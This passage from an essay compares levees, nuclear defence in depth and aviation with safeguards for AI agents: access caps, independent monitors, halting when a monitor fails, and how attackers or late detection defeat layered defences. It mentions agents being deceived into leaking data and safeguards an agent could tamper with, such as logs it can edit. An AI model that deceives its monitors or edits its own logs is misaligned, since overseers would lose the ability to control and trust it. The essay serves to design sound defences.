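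Suppose a valley floods once in 10 years on average and each flood costs €10 million, for an average of €1 million a year. A levee that fails once in 100 years cuts that average to €100,000. If people then build behind the levee until a flood would cost €100 million, the average returns to €1 million a year, and each flood, though rarer, costs ten times as much. The levee may still have been worth building, because the valley now has more homes and businesses.

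After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began building a larger levee system, and its planners counted the development of newly protected land among the benefits. Builders put up homes on low ground in the east of the city. When the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80 percent of the city, including much of that newer housing.

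The New Orleans case alone cannot establish how much of the construction on low ground the levees caused, because the city might have spread there anyway. Governments also tend to build levees where many people already live, so a simple comparison between protected and unprotected land would overstate the levees' effect.

The Netherlands is the best-known example of how losses can stay low as exposure grows, if protection improves faster. A flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. The Dutch then built far stronger defences, and no flood since has come close to that death toll, although the population and wealth behind the defences have grown a great deal. However, 73 years without a disaster is weak evidence about very rare floods. Taken alone, it rules out only failures more frequent than about one every 24 years. The case for the Dutch defences rests mostly on engineering, and a breach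 in a crowded district would do more damage now than in 1953.

### What carries over to agents

Kletz's principle carries over best, in the form of hazard removal. But data is harder to remove than hazardous chemicals because it is so easily copied. A company that takes the customer database away from its email agent also has to remove any copies left in backups, logs, old attachments and the agent's own memory.

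Farmer's curve can help a company decide how much data an agent should be able to reach. Suppose a company would tolerate one leak of 10 customer records a year. With a slope of −1.5, it should accept a leak of 1,000 records only once in 1,000 years, and a leak of 100,000 only once in a million years. No test could show that an agent meets the limit for 100,000 records, but the company could meet it by never giving one agent access to that many. In practice, a strict limit on large losses therefore becomes a limit on how much each agent can access.

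The Canadian limit on claimed reliability also transfers well to AI agents. If a supplier calculates that its monitor misses one harmful action in a million, a cautious buyer could still refuse to count on any single safeguard for better than 1 in 1,000, and ask for a second, independent one to make up the difference. The right limit for agents might be 1 in 100, because the IAEA considers failure rates hard to assess when software or common causes are involved.

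The rule against running with a safeguard missing also applies to AI agents. If an agent's monitor goes down, the agent should stop, even if its sandbox still works. OpenAI would have broken this rule in July 2026, when it ran hacking tests without switching on monitors it already had.

The IAEA's reason for putting prevention first, that late action is less reliable, applies only partly to AI agents. A damaged reactor puts its own containment under heat and pressure, but a payment cap at the bank works as well after an agent is deceived as before. Late action is therefore not necessarily less reliable when it depends on a limit outside the agent's reach. The argument applies much more strongly to safeguards that the failure can affect, such as a monitor built on the same model or a log that the agent can edit.

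Something similar to the levee effect also happens when companies give a more reliable agent more access, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Just as towns can restrict building behind a levee, a company can cap an agent's access before the better model arrives and require a separate decision to raise the cap.

### Where the comparisons break down

Most industrial safety calculations assume that faults are accidental, and that two independent safeguards therefore seldom fail together. An attacker can study each safeguard in advance, look for weaknesses, and try to make both fail at once.

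*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that a nuclear plant's layers of physical protection are not independent, because they all help detect or delay an intruder and are useful only if someone responds. Suppose fences and doors delay an intruder for 15 minutes and guards need 10 minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds at the outer fence, the guards arrive in time. If the intruder avoids that alarm and sets one off only at the last door, with four minutes left, the guards arrive too late and the fences have not helped. Late detection can make an agent's defences useless in the same way.

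Incidents involving agents also leave people less time to respond. According to the IAEA, most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the fault and restore cooling. *Titanic*'s passengers had more than two hours before the ship sank. An agent can send a database in a second, so the levels of defence that depend on people thinking under pressure, which matter a great deal in a reactor, may have no time to work.

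Aviation's approach depends on a design that stays the same. An airliner type may fly for decades while engineers learn from every fault. But a company may change its agent's model several times a year, and evidence about the old model applies only partly to the new one. Aviation's rules for critical software also require developers to trace the code back to written requirements, which nobody can do with the billions of learned numbers inside a language model.

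Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, but the copies can be faster to fix than a fleet of aircraft. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct or withdraw all the copies at once, whereas changing the 737 MAX fleet took many months. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot recall the copies that users already have.

Data on failures is scarce for AI agents, as it is for nuclear power, but for a different reason. Meltdowns are so rare that engineers have few to study, whereas agents already carry out enormous numbers of tasks, but companies rarely count the failures consistently or publish them. Aviation became good at measuring risk partly because official investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings, and because crews report smaller events before they turn into accidents. Developers and their customers could collect the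 same kind of record for agents. They would still learn little from it about attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they could see how often agents make ordinary mistakes and how often each safeguard stops them.
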